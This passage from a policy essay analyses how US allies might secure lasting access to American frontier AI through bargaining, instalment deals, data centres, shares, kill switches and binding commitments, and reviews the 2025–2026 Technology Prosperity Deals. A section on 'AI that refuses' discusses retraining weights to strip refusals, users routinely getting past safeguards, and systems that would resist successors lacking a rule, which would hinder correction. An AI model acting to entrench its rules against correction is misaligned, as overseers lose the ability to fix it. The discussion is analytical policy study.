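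Leicht sees little point in an ally paying for its own model that stays a few months behind the best ones. If the best models are decisive and Washington withholds them, a weaker model will not help, and if Washington does not withhold them, the ally can buy them. But an ally has to decide before it knows which will happen. Even if a weaker model is useless as a threat, it can keep hospitals and ministries running after a sudden cut-off. Leicht also accepts that such models slightly weaken American companies' bargaining position. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that allies pay for a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. Clayton and colleagues' finding that a small rival can take away much of a dominant supplier's power supports this proposal.

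Siding with China politically would be a far larger step. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) warns that a country which aligns with one superpower may have to accept its standards and lose access to the other bloc's technology and markets. Japan and South Korea would also risk their American military protection. Washington is therefore much less likely to believe that Japan would change sides to get a Chinese model than that a Japanese company would download one. Even some purely technical uses of Chinese AI are doubtful. Brookings expects that regulators and insurers may refuse to have a Chinese controller in a power grid or hospital at any price.

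### A frontier model of their own

The allies would start from far behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives figures for AI computing capacity that put the United States nearly 14 times ahead of the rest of the G7 combined. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, set out what a serious attempt to catch up would involve. His $500 billion estimate is an informed guess, with these main parts:

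| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Using rented and government computers at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI agents to help write the code | 3 |

The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and 5–6 gigawatts of power. For comparison, Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to Brookings. Leicht thinks the allies might have a frontier model within two years of the launch if everything went well.

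They would have to buy the chips from an American company, though, and Washington could forbid the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond to a ban by withholding EUV machines, materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. He thinks this is more likely to work than an ordinary Dutch threat because many countries would act together and ask only for sales to continue. Nvidia, which has influence in Washington, might take the allies' side because the shortage would hurt it directly.

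The plan has drawbacks as a way to get better terms. Leicht expects the Americans to tolerate the project because they will not take it seriously, but in that case it will not persuade them to offer more access. The allies would also be using their best chokepoints to protect the project, so they could not trade them for anything else. The project makes more sense as Leicht presents it, as a last resort for a world where no promise of access is reliable.

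guywj would rather pool the chokepoints to bargain for access and save the $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, its members would at least have learned this from a much cheaper experiment.

### Data centres and large markets

An ally can refuse a building permit or a grid connection immediately and without losing much, so an AI company should take the threat seriously. But the company can usually go elsewhere. Leicht lists Australia, Scandinavia, Spain, Portugal, France and Finland among the places with spare electricity. When several hosts are willing, none can demand much more than the next would accept. The United Arab Emirates did better because it could offer capital, energy and a useful location together, as Chatham House notes.

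A company cannot move a data centre once it is built, so the host country gains some power over the company. The host could cut off the electricity or raise taxes, but it could not make the company hand over its best model, and the chips would lose value while the two sides argued.

Large markets are harder to replace than sites. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, or 13.6% of the bloc's GDP. That is 200 times the public money available for the EU's new computing centres. Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments reserve part of their procurement for one another's suppliers, especially in hospitals, power grids, telecommunications and defence, where control of a system can matter more than its price. The money is already in their budgets, and guaranteed orders would help new suppliers raise capital.

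Public services would suffer if the allied products were worse. World trade rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they have security exceptions. An EU proposal of June 2026 would let public buyers of cloud and AI systems consider more than price, but Brookings doubts that it would change much. As for consumers, Leicht observes that technology companies long accepted expensive rules because the European market is so large, but have recently become less willing to do so.

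### The temptation of a separate deal

Several of these threats would be stronger if allies made them together, but Washington can try to split the group. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* describes splitting allies as President Trump's preferred approach, since the United States has more leverage over individual countries than over a united bloc.

Suppose three allies would each get 30 by negotiating alone and 50 by jointly threatening to withhold supplies. The threat works only if all three take part, and if one leaves, the others get 20 each. The leader would have to give a united group 150. If it instead offers one member 55 to leave, it gives up only 55 + 20 + 20 = 95. Each member has reason to take the 55 and to fear that another will take it first. A member that expects the group to fail will settle alone for 30 rather than risk ending up with 20.

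Britain is a likely target for such an offer. Leicht imagines Washington promising it huge data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that it would refuse. He doesn't expect Britain, Japan or South Korea to be reliable members of an allied frontier project, because they need American security guarantees. That would leave the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders, and the coercion shield would lack South Korean memory chips. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) nevertheless urges Britain to help bring such countries together.

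Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start and forfeit them if they leave. In the example, a deposit of 10 would be enough to defeat an offer of 55. But the leader could offer up to 110 before it would do better to deal with the united group, so only a deposit of at least 60 would be completely safe, which is more than the entire deal is worth to a member.

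Brookings proposes a looser arrangement in which members could use the shared computers and sell to one another's governments only as long as they kept contributing, but could still work with American or Chinese companies. Governments would find this easier to join because they would not have to choose between the group and Washington. Members would stay only if the shared benefits were real. Airbus had its own money and binding orders from its first customers, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

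### Do shared factories give allies leverage?

Leicht's preferred source of leverage is industry. He argues in the roadmap that advanced AI will multiply what a country's factories, laboratories and armed forces can already do. The United States would then gain from allies with more of this capacity, and should be willing to trade AI access for it. In a later essay, *The Alliance Engine*, he proposed combining American models with European manufacturing, as Caffarra (2026) recounts in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Governments would encourage joint ventures between manufacturers and AI companies, making each side too dependent on the other to cheat it.

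Caffarra thinks this would destroy the leverage it is supposed to create. Profits go to the side with better alternatives, and a factory that has rebuilt its work around one model no longer has any. The model would have access to designs, trade secrets, prices, margins and correspondence, and she sees no reason to trust that this information would stay in Europe. She also doesn't expect a contract to hold for long as circumstances change. She thinks Europeans made a similar mistake when they built businesses on American search engines and app stores and assumed that the owners would share the profits fairly, even though there were two million apps and only two app stores.

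Nash's formula can help locate the disagreement. Suppose a manufacturer could earn 40 with an open model, an American AI company could earn 10 from other work, and the two could earn 100 together. The manufacturer gets (100 + 40 − 10) / 2 = 65. Some years later, it depends on the American model and could earn only 20 without it. If the two renegotiate, its share falls to 55. If the AI company has also learned enough to earn 30 by helping a rival factory, the manufacturer gets 45.

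That is much less than 65, as Caffarra would predict, but still more than the 40 it could have earned with the open model. Integration becomes a trap in this example only when the AI company could earn more than 40 by leaving with what it has learned. That might well happen to a maker of ordinary car parts with many competitors. The German firm Zeiss is much harder to replace because it has a monopoly on the mirrors in EUV machines.

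Brookings accepts much of Caffarra's concern about lock-in but thinks companies can limit the risk. They can train shared models without letting raw data leave the plant, and insist on systems that work with more than one supplier's model. Caffarra would go further and have Europe build its own computing infrastructure. That infrastructure would probably still run on American chips for now, as Noetra will, so it would reduce Europe's dependence on American AI companies more than its dependence on Washington.

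Leicht acknowledges the risk, writing in *The Moonshot* that no economic incentive truly binds the present US administration, but he still considers integration the allies' best chance. He and Caffarra differ more over the alternative to integration. A German factory has little reason to accept deep dependence if an open model can run it nearly as well as an American model can. But if the American model is much better, a factory that refuses it may lose its customers to one that uses it.

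## What agreements can an ally rationally accept now?

An ally with bargaining power today needs to exchange it for something that will still be worth having later. Because the ally cannot enforce promises about future years, it should count only what it receives immediately and the later benefits the leader would still choose to provide after becoming strong. It should accept an agreement if these are together worth at least as much as what it could secure alone.

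Let N be what the ally receives now, minus anything it hands over. Let K be the value, next period, of the benefits that the leader would go on providing by choice. With D for the ally's secured value today and δ for the discount factor, the ally should accept if:

N + δK ≥ D

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an ally could secure 3 alone and that from next period the leader will be able to take 8 out of 10. The leader offers the ally all of today's benefits, worth 1, and signs a treaty promising it 4 of the 10 later. If the leader kept the treaty, the offer would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. But a leader that can take 8 has no reason to leave the ally more than 2, so the offer is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The ally should refuse unless it can get at least 0.2 more now or about 0.22 more later.

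K may be well below that maximum. When the stronger side makes the offers, as in one of Powell's models, K is only what the ally could still get by walking away after the shift. But the leader may have its own reasons to keep providing some things. Forethought hopes that competition between AI companies will lower their prices, and that most of the gains from AI will go to the owners of whatever AI has to work with, such as factories, skilled workers, supplier relationships and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States. If this is right, American companies will want to sell to allies anyway, and allies will benefit from buying. A clause that requires such sales passes the test, but an ally should not give up much for it.

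### Getting paid before the shift

The safest agreement delivers its benefits at the start. An AI company could install processors that the ally owns, or train the ally's engineers. It could also let the ally use a new model to find and repair flaws in its banks and power grids. The repairs would remain if access ended, just as British physicists kept what they had learned at Los Alamos. But an ally cannot stockpile access, because it will want models that do not exist yet. The leader also has to trust the ally to keep its side of the agreement after it has received the benefits.

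A bigger difficulty is that the leader may not have enough to give today, even if it will soon be very rich. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, compare such a state to a borrower that is short of cash but solvent. In their example, two states share benefits worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. After power shifts, the rising state will have an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.5, so it will be able to secure 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 = 9.5, or about 9 in today's terms. Without credit, it can offer only this year's 1. If it could borrow against its future income, it could pay the other state several times as much immediately.

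A small loan would save the AI bargain above. The leader borrows 0.2 from outside lenders and gives the ally 1.2 now, which brings the ally's total to 1.2 + 1.8 = 3. Next period the leader repays about 0.22 out of the 8 it can then secure. The leader's total is about 7 in today's terms, compared with the 4 it would get if the bargain collapsed.

The leader has more reason to repay lenders than to keep its word to an ally, because a default would make it harder to borrow again for any purpose. Krainin and colleagues assume that it repays whenever it can. But the loan has to come from outside the bargain, because an ally that lent the money would just get back its own 0.2 and another promise from the leader.

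Borrowing also becomes expensive when the shift is uncertain. If the safe interest rate is 5%, a borrower that is sure to repay owes 105 on a loan of 100. If the borrower can repay only if its power grows, and the chance of that is 50%, it must promise 210. If the chance is small enough, nobody will lend. This matters less for the US government, which could repay a modest loan without any AI boom, than for a company whose income depends on one.

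Congress seems unlikely to borrow money to compensate allies for American success. AI companies do something closer to this when they raise money based on expected revenue and spend it on data centres abroad. The host country then gets part of the future income from AI early, as wages, grid connections and taxes.

An ally and the leader can also reduce the need for trust by exchanging things in small steps. Suppose an ally agrees to supply machines worth 40 in return for a year of access. If it ships them all in January, it can lose 40. If it ships a quarter of them every three months, and only while access continues, it can lose no more than 10 at a time. Shorter steps also help because Powell's condition applies to each period separately, and less power shifts in three months than in a year.

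Such an exchange lasts as long as the leader values the next shipment more than what it would save by not paying for the last one. It fails when the leader no longer needs the shipments, and it may fail earlier if both sides can predict when that will happen. An ally that expects to receive nothing for its final shipment won't send it, so the leader has no reason to pay for the one before, and so on back to the first. This early failure is less likely if the two sides are unsure when the leader will find a substitute. Instalments also suit only some goods. The Netherlands can license lithography machines in batches and withdraw the engineers who service them if the leader stops paying, but a country that gives up its own AI project in stages can't expect to get it back.

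Small steps do not solve the problem of a long decline either, because, as Krainin showed, many small shifts in power can add up to a large one. An ally should therefore ask where the exchange will leave it after ten years, as well as whether it can withstand the next step.

### Data centres and shares

Forethought proposes that allies build secure data centres for frontier AI companies in their own countries in return for guaranteed access. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could offer about a gigawatt in one to two years could reasonably ask for access on equal terms. The companies might want some of their computers outside the United States because they risk a political backlash against data centres at home. Forethought adds that foreign sites would strengthen the companies against the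 US government, which had threatened Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance.

The building and the processors stay in the host country after the power shift, but the best model might not. Brookings describes the export-control order of June 2026 as barring foreign nationals. An order like that applies to users wherever the computers are, so a data centre in Norway would not have preserved Norwegians' access. The company could also delete its model from the site remotely.

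The host would still have the processors, though, and could use them to run an open model widely. A data centre therefore helps the ally most if the contract lets the host take over some of the machines after a cut-off, and if local staff know how to operate them. The protection fades as the chips age, so the contract should also require the company to replace them regularly.

Allies could also buy shares in AI companies. Forethought suggests that once these companies go public, allied countries could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in return for guarantees of access. The shares would pay most if American companies took most of the gains from AI, which is the outcome allies have most reason to fear. If a national fund bought $50 billion of shares and their price rose tenfold, the fund would have $500 billion to buy AI services or support workers who had lost their jobs.

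The income from shares would probably survive the shift, because US courts protect shareholders and most of the other owners would be American. Washington could still tax foreign holders more heavily or freeze their shares. The guarantee of access is much weaker, because a company that owes its shareholders access must still obey export controls. So shares protect an ally more against high prices than against a refusal to sell.

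Forethought also recommends that allies use frontier AI as widely as possible, so that companies would lose more by cutting them off. But this fails the test unless the ally keeps a substitute ready. A company with customers worldwide might lose a few percent of its revenue if it cut Britain off, while British hospitals and banks would lose systems they need every day. Wide use may still be worthwhile for productivity, but it doesn't make the promise of access more secure.

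### Limiting what the leader can do later

The analysis so far assumes that the leader's future strength is fixed. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) considers a rising state that can give up some of that strength to save a deal. In his model, two states bargain over both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. They always reach a peaceful agreement, however large the coming shift in power, because the rising state can hand over enough resources now to keep itself from demanding too much later. In the AI example, such a limit on the leader's strength, rather than its goodwill, could provide the small amount of restraint needed to keep the ally from leaving.

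States have made agreements of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, and tension grew between the two former allies. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with Japan, France and Italy to limit their navies. Chadefaux counts 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones that the signatories agreed to destroy. In 1951, France, Germany and other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines. The German economy could keep growing, but Germany would have found it hard to rearm without its neighbours noticing.

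Chadefaux also identifies several conditions under which such bargains fail, and AI meets most of them. States cannot hand over experience or skill as they can ships, and much of an AI lead consists of what researchers know. He thinks this matters less than it seems because skill needs material resources to be useful, and frontier AI needs enormous numbers of processors. Bargains may also fail when a capability arrives in one jump, as with a country's first nuclear weapon. If AI research suddenly speeds up at some threshold, the leader may have no intermediate concession to offer, because stopping short would give up too much and crossing the threshold would reassure nobody.

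Another obstacle is that the same resources can produce both wealth and power. Chadefaux doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The same data centre can design both weapons and medicines, so a limit on American computing would deprive Americans of much of what they hope to gain from AI. In the version of the model where wealth and power overlap, bargaining can also fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The rising state would have to sacrifice a great deal now for later gains, and a president near the end of a term may not want to.

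The most serious obstacle is China. A state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against every other. The United States could not destroy processors to reassure Europe without losing ground to China, and most allies wouldn't want it to destroy them. Moving some of the processors to allied countries would be a better concession, because it would reduce American power over the allies while preserving the combined capacity of the United States and its allies, provided that the allies could be relied on against China.

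Domestic opponents can also undo a limit after a government agrees to it. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted further limits on Japan's navy in 1930, many right-wing politicians and army officers saw this as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him.

An agreement could let allies punish a breach instead of limiting the leader's growth. Forethought suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on US data centres, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. If the United States withdrew access after developing superintelligence, the allies could destroy the data centres. A related proposal is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as orbit.

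In principle, a threat to disable the leader's data centres solves the problem where instalments fail, because it does not depend on the leader needing anything from the allies. But the leader must believe that the allies would carry it out. Suppose the leader would gain 4 by withdrawing access and lose 6 if the allies disabled its data centres. The threat deters the leader only if it thinks the allies are more than two-thirds likely to act. To do so, they would have to attack the property of a far stronger country that had not attacked them, and they would lose whatever access they had left.

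The leader could also build new data centres without switches, or use its better AI to find and disable the existing switches. China might learn to trigger them, and an ally could use them for blackmail in an unrelated dispute. Forethought regards the idea as a late-stage option, for after governments have understood what AI means for their security. A mechanism that temporarily shut down a small share of the computers would be easier for Washington to accept and for allies to use, but it would deter less.

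### Which parts of "chips for access" pass?

Forethought combines its exchange of chips for access with several of these ideas, which are meant to make a later breach less likely. Some clauses would hold up much better than others after the shift in power.

| Clause | Does it pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Continued supply of chips and equipment in return for access | For now | The leader keeps paying only while it needs the next shipment |
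| Data centres in allied countries | In part | The ally keeps the computers, but Washington can forbid access to the model |
| Investment in AI companies | In part | The ally probably keeps the income, but not the access |
| Wide use of American AI | No | A cut-off would usually hurt the ally more than the company |
| Diplomatic and military support | Only while the leader still needs it | Past support gives the leader no reason to pay later |
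| Allied factories, robots, batteries and chip plants | Yes | The ally owns them, and AI is likely to make them more useful |
| Means of disabling American data centres | Only if they keep working | The leader has strong reasons to refuse or remove them |

The central exchange is sound as long as the allies deliver gradually. It could last for years with the Netherlands or South Korea, because Dutch chipmaking equipment and South Korean memory chips are hard to replace. But once the United States has a decisive lead, only the disabling mechanism binds it, and that is the clause most likely to be dropped in negotiation. Forethought therefore adds its second demand, about how developers design superintelligence.

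Forethought also wants allies to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, because it regards China as the only real alternative source of frontier AI. It admits that this is far outside what governments will currently discuss. A credible Chinese alternative would raise both D, what the ally can secure now, and K, since the leader would have to match that alternative later. A threat that isn't credible would raise neither and may lose the ally some goodwill in Washington.

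### What have the technology agreements since 2025 bound anyone to do?

The United States has signed separate Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, but none of the three is legally binding.

Britain and the United States signed the first Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments "intend to" collaborate on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, but they take on no legal obligations and commit no money. Either government can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The memorandum becomes operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. The general terms of that deal, which the White House published in May 2025, are not legally binding either.

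The AI clauses cover joint research, exports of chips, data centres and models, and a partnership between the British and American AI testing institutes. Britain gets no promise of access to any American model.

Japan signed a similar document the next month, the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025). It creates no binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law, and it also has a 180-day exit and no funding. It took effect on signature, without waiting for a trade deal. The two governments intend to rigorously enforce and strengthen existing protections for sensitive technology, which Washington wants from its allies. The memorandum again includes no promise of frontier access in return.

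The South Korean deal is also nonbinding and unfunded, according to McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025). Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that such memoranda could lead to significant collaboration if governments supported them, but might take years to produce results. Earlier in 2025, the State Department had closed the office that oversaw thousands of scientific agreements. In February 2026, four months after signing the deal, South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group for it (MLex, *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*).

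The trade negotiations of the same period contained much more specific commitments, and here the ally was to pay the leader. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) lists South Korea's promises to invest $150 billion in shipbuilding and another $200 billion in other areas. In return, the United States would generally charge a 15% tariff on Korean goods and reduce its tariffs on cars. Under the acceptance test, a declining ally should instead be collecting early payments from the leader, although South Korea was buying tariff relief and not access to AI.

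Britain's memorandum did little to constrain Washington. The deal stalled almost immediately over food standards, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Talks resumed in February 2026, but by October the revival was only partial, as Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. American companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, but some of those pledges had since been abandoned.

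Ventura (2026) reports in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that the British government signalled in August that it might reconsider the tax, after Washington threatened a 100% tariff and warned that it was "not a bluff". Kirkwood adds that the government reportedly meant to replace the tax with a global arrangement once one existed, rather than simply scrap it. Giving up the tax might be sensible if it prevented the tariff, but it would be a poor trade for the technology deal, which does not oblige the United States to provide anything.

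In late September the British and US defence ministries were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The same week, news broke that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from testers at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2025 memorandum names the institute in a clause about understanding "the most advanced model capabilities", but the clause gave Britain no right to see the models, so Washington could make the request without withdrawing from the memorandum. According to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), the administration changed its mind in October, but it allowed the companies to share the models and did not require them to. Britain's early access still depends on the goodwill of the companies and the White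 House.

### Is a weak promise better than none?

A government could reasonably reply that a nonbinding agreement is better than nothing. Officials get to know each other, and a public promise makes a breach more embarrassing. In Tingley's surveys, Americans were less willing to press an advantage over another country after a public agreement. The existing partnership may also have helped end the request about British testers.

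An ally can rationally accept a promise it doubts if it gives up nothing by accepting. Suppose an ally could secure a payoff of 3 alone, and the leader offers a promise worth 5 if kept. If the ally can sign and still fall back on its 3 after a breach, it cannot lose by signing, however small the chance that the leader keeps its word.

An ally that must give up its alternatives needs more confidence that the leader will keep its promise. If a breach would leave the ally with only 1, signing is worthwhile only if the leader is at least 50% likely to keep the promise, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, which is what the ally would get without signing. If the ally keeps most of its alternatives and a breach would leave it with 2.5, a 20% chance is enough. Giving up alternatives also makes a breach more likely, because the leader then has less to lose.

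An ally can give up its alternatives to American AI without deciding to. If its parliament believes it has secured access to American AI, it may stop paying for the country's own computers, and companies may stop testing other suppliers. An ally that signs an exclusivity clause gives up those alternatives openly. It could therefore lose more from the clause in the draft letter for Pax Silica members than it was likely to gain from a nonbinding declaration.

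An ally can limit the damage by making only concessions it can reverse about as quickly as the leader can withdraw. Britain could suspend its digital tax for a year at a time instead of repealing it, and the Netherlands could approve exports in batches. But an ally that closes a national computing project in return for a promise with a 180-day exit will need years to rebuild it, and may lose its engineers to jobs in California in the meantime.

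## Can the leader make its promises believable?

A leader that intends to treat its allies well also has a commitment problem, because allies that doubt its promises will hold back equipment or pay for duplicates of what it already offers. Patell and Guest have studied a similar problem with adversaries. They ask how the United States could convince a rival such as China that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten the rival's survival. Their term for this strategy is *restraint*. The United States would have to give something up, but they think restraint could still serve its interests, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States gained its lead. Washington at times did something similar during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory.

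### Why an honest assurance may not last

A penalty that would deter the United States today might have little effect once AI had made the country much richer. If the American economy grew tenfold, losing $500 billion would hurt about as much as losing $50 billion does now. Past good behaviour also becomes weak evidence once the balance of power has changed. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

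Intentions can also change (the *type shift problem*). Presidents leave office, and officials who stay may change their minds when domination becomes possible. No American official has ever held that much power, so a rival can't use past behavior to judge how one would use it.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival can accept. Let p be the chance that a leader which is restrained now will have turned aggressive by the time it dominates. Let c be the cost to the rival of acting early, and H the harm it would suffer from an aggressive leader. The rival will hold off only if:

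p ≤ c / H

If the rival would lose 10 by acting early and 100 if the leader changes, it will tolerate up to a 10% chance of that change. A single election could create a larger risk.

But a real rival would have other doubts. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive lead, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if it can, and a 60% chance that Washington would then abuse it. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%, which is enough to make the rival act. If American assurances reduce the chance of abuse from 60% to 40%, the overall risk falls to 10% and the rival can wait. Patell and Guest therefore think that restraint could work even if nobody fully trusts it. The promise may also not need to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

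### Costs that an aggressive leader would also pay

Governments often try to prove their intentions by doing something expensive, which political scientists call a *costly signal*. A *sunk cost* is a cost that the leader bears upfront and cannot recover. Such a signal works only if a leader with bad intentions would refuse to bear the cost.

Suppose the leader would lose 10 if the rival attacked early. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by dominating the rival later, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival offers to hold off if the leader pays for a signal. The restrained leader will pay up to 10, the loss it avoids. The aggressive leader will pay up to 60, because it avoids the same loss and also keeps its chance to gain 50. The aggressive leader will therefore pay any price the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

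An ally faces the same difficulty if it threatens to withhold equipment rather than to attack. A leader that plans to exploit the ally later gains more from getting the equipment now than one that plans to keep its promises, so its opening offer should be at least as generous. An early payment is still worth having, but the ally should not treat it as proof of what the leader will do next.

*Instalment costs*, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader pays them whether or not it abuses its lead, so they don't deter abuse either.

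*Tying hands* means arranging to face a penalty only if one breaks a promise. Governments usually do this by making the promise in public, so that voters and other governments will object to a breach. In the example, a penalty of at least 50 would deter even the aggressive leader. The rival would still not know which kind of leader it faced, but this would not matter because both kinds would keep the promise.

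Patell and Guest doubt that harm to its reputation alone would be enough to stop the leader from breaking its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the breach made the United States stronger. Foreign governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore that punishment. It would still lose something by ruling over resentful countries instead of simply outgrowing them, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to rely on.

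Congress could raise the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest laws that would require the president to consult it before using force, and would tighten the rules for reporting covert operations. These laws would have to be worded to cover AI weapons. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but AI weapons might finish an attack in a day without any soldiers taking part. Appointing officials with a record of restraint would help a little. So would regular diplomacy, because a rival that talks to Washington every month is more likely to notice when intentions change. Patell and Guest think none of these measures is likely to be enough alone, but several together might be.

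*Reducible costs* rely less on reputation. The leader pays at the start and recovers the money by behaving well. It could, for example, put assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and keeps or destroys them if the leader breaks its promise. An aggressive leader that had deposited 60 would lose 10 overall by taking the 50.

The leader might wait until it got its deposit back and then break the promise. To prevent this, Patell and Guest propose a deposit of AI chips, which the United States could keep in another country indefinitely and still use remotely. The deposit also has to stay large compared with what the leader could gain by breaking the promise, so they suggest depositing historical artefacts too, because AI would not make these more plentiful. A dominant leader might still seize the deposit by force, and Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept any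 such scheme today.

### Building AI that refuses

A leader could also try to make it impossible to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build weapons that fire only after an attack, or missiles that shut down when they cross into another country's airspace. The missile rule is easier to enforce, because a machine can determine its own location more reliably than it can determine who attacked first. But neither kind of weapon would reassure anyone if the leader also kept a large arsenal of ordinary ones.

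Developers could leave dangerous abilities out of AI systems or train the systems not to use them against other countries. Leaving them out is difficult because they may appear as a by-product of general ability. Even a system that cannot plan an attack might invent something that people could use for one.

Developers set out how an AI system should behave in a document called a *model specification*. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. They think this would be a useful signal even if officials could get round it fairly easily. The government could also require a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever anyone removed the rule, and strict limits on who could use the altered system. An official who wanted to misuse the system would then have to involve more people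 and leave a record.

Turning the signal into a guarantee is much harder. Current training methods sometimes fail, and users regularly find ways to make AI systems do what their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. A foreign government would therefore have to check both the original training and every later change. It would also have to make sure the United States had no secret system without the rule, perhaps by tracking large amounts of American computing power.

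AI systems also help build their successors. A system that refused to attack other countries might help train one that would attack them. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on a successor unless the successor would have the same rule. But this would make it harder to correct a system whose goals turned out badly, and someone could use the same method to make harmful rules permanent.

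Forethought's second demand, for superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries, would be a guarantee of this kind. The optimistic argument is that the United States could still protect itself and become as rich as it liked, and would lose only the ability to seize control of other countries, which Forethought doubts it wants. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and would not threaten its data centres or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

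Forethought also says that a truly binding version would have to leave the United States unable to attack its allies even if it retrained the AI, switched it off, built a stronger one, changed its laws or sent soldiers to destroy the data centres. That would mean permanently giving military and political power to AI. Inspectors could not verify the guarantee by examining the training alone. They would have to judge whether people and other AI systems together could defeat the one that was supposed to refuse, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

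Allies have their own reason to hesitate over the binding version, because if no American could switch off an AI system, no ally could either. Forethought expects a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point at which it becomes irreversible. For now, it recommends only that allies ask to see the specifications of powerful AI systems used by the US government, and argue that military AI must obey international law. These requests fit Patell and Guest's idea of making abuse slower and more visible, and they don't depend on a perfect guarantee.

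### What an ally would need instead

Britain and Japan have more reason to fear that the United States will exclude them from its best AI than that it will destroy them. A leader could respect every border and still refuse to sell other countries its AI. Forethought therefore also mentions the possibility of training superintelligence to ensure that these countries keep equal access to frontier AI. Most of the technical problems would remain, and the United States would give up more, because it would also lose the right to decide who uses its technology.

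Allies are in some ways easier to reassure than rivals. The leader gains much less from excluding a paying customer than from dominating a rival, so a smaller penalty can deter exclusion. American voters and members of Congress probably also care more about promises to friends than to adversaries, and American companies would lose sales if the leader excluded allies.

Patell and Guest's main argument for restraint is that it could prevent a war, but allies do not threaten one. The leader therefore has no reason to give up more for an ally's trust than the ally's cooperation is worth. If the ally's equipment or support is worth only 3 to the leader, the leader will not accept a deposit scheme that costs it 4 to run.

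Allies may also act on less suspicion than their friendly relations would suggest. Exclusion does less harm than conquest, but protecting against it takes a much smaller sacrifice than going to war. Suppose an ally would lose 20 if it were excluded and would have to give up 2 to get a reliable substitute. It should get the substitute once it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 10%. With these invented numbers, the rival would attack at the same level of risk.

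A promise of access is also harder to define than a promise not to attack. The leader has to renew it with every new model. An ally can tell at once if its own access ends, but it may not know if American agencies are using a better model. The leader will also sometimes have good reasons to withhold a model, such as when criminals have found a way around its safeguards. A promise without a security exception would be dangerous, but a broad exception would let the leader withhold access in almost any case.

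### The cut-off of June 2026

Washington used a security justification of this kind in June 2026. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, access to its Mythos Preview model, which about 50 organisations already had (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new countries included Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to get access, according to sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

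A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefence. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The letter arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company disabled both models worldwide.

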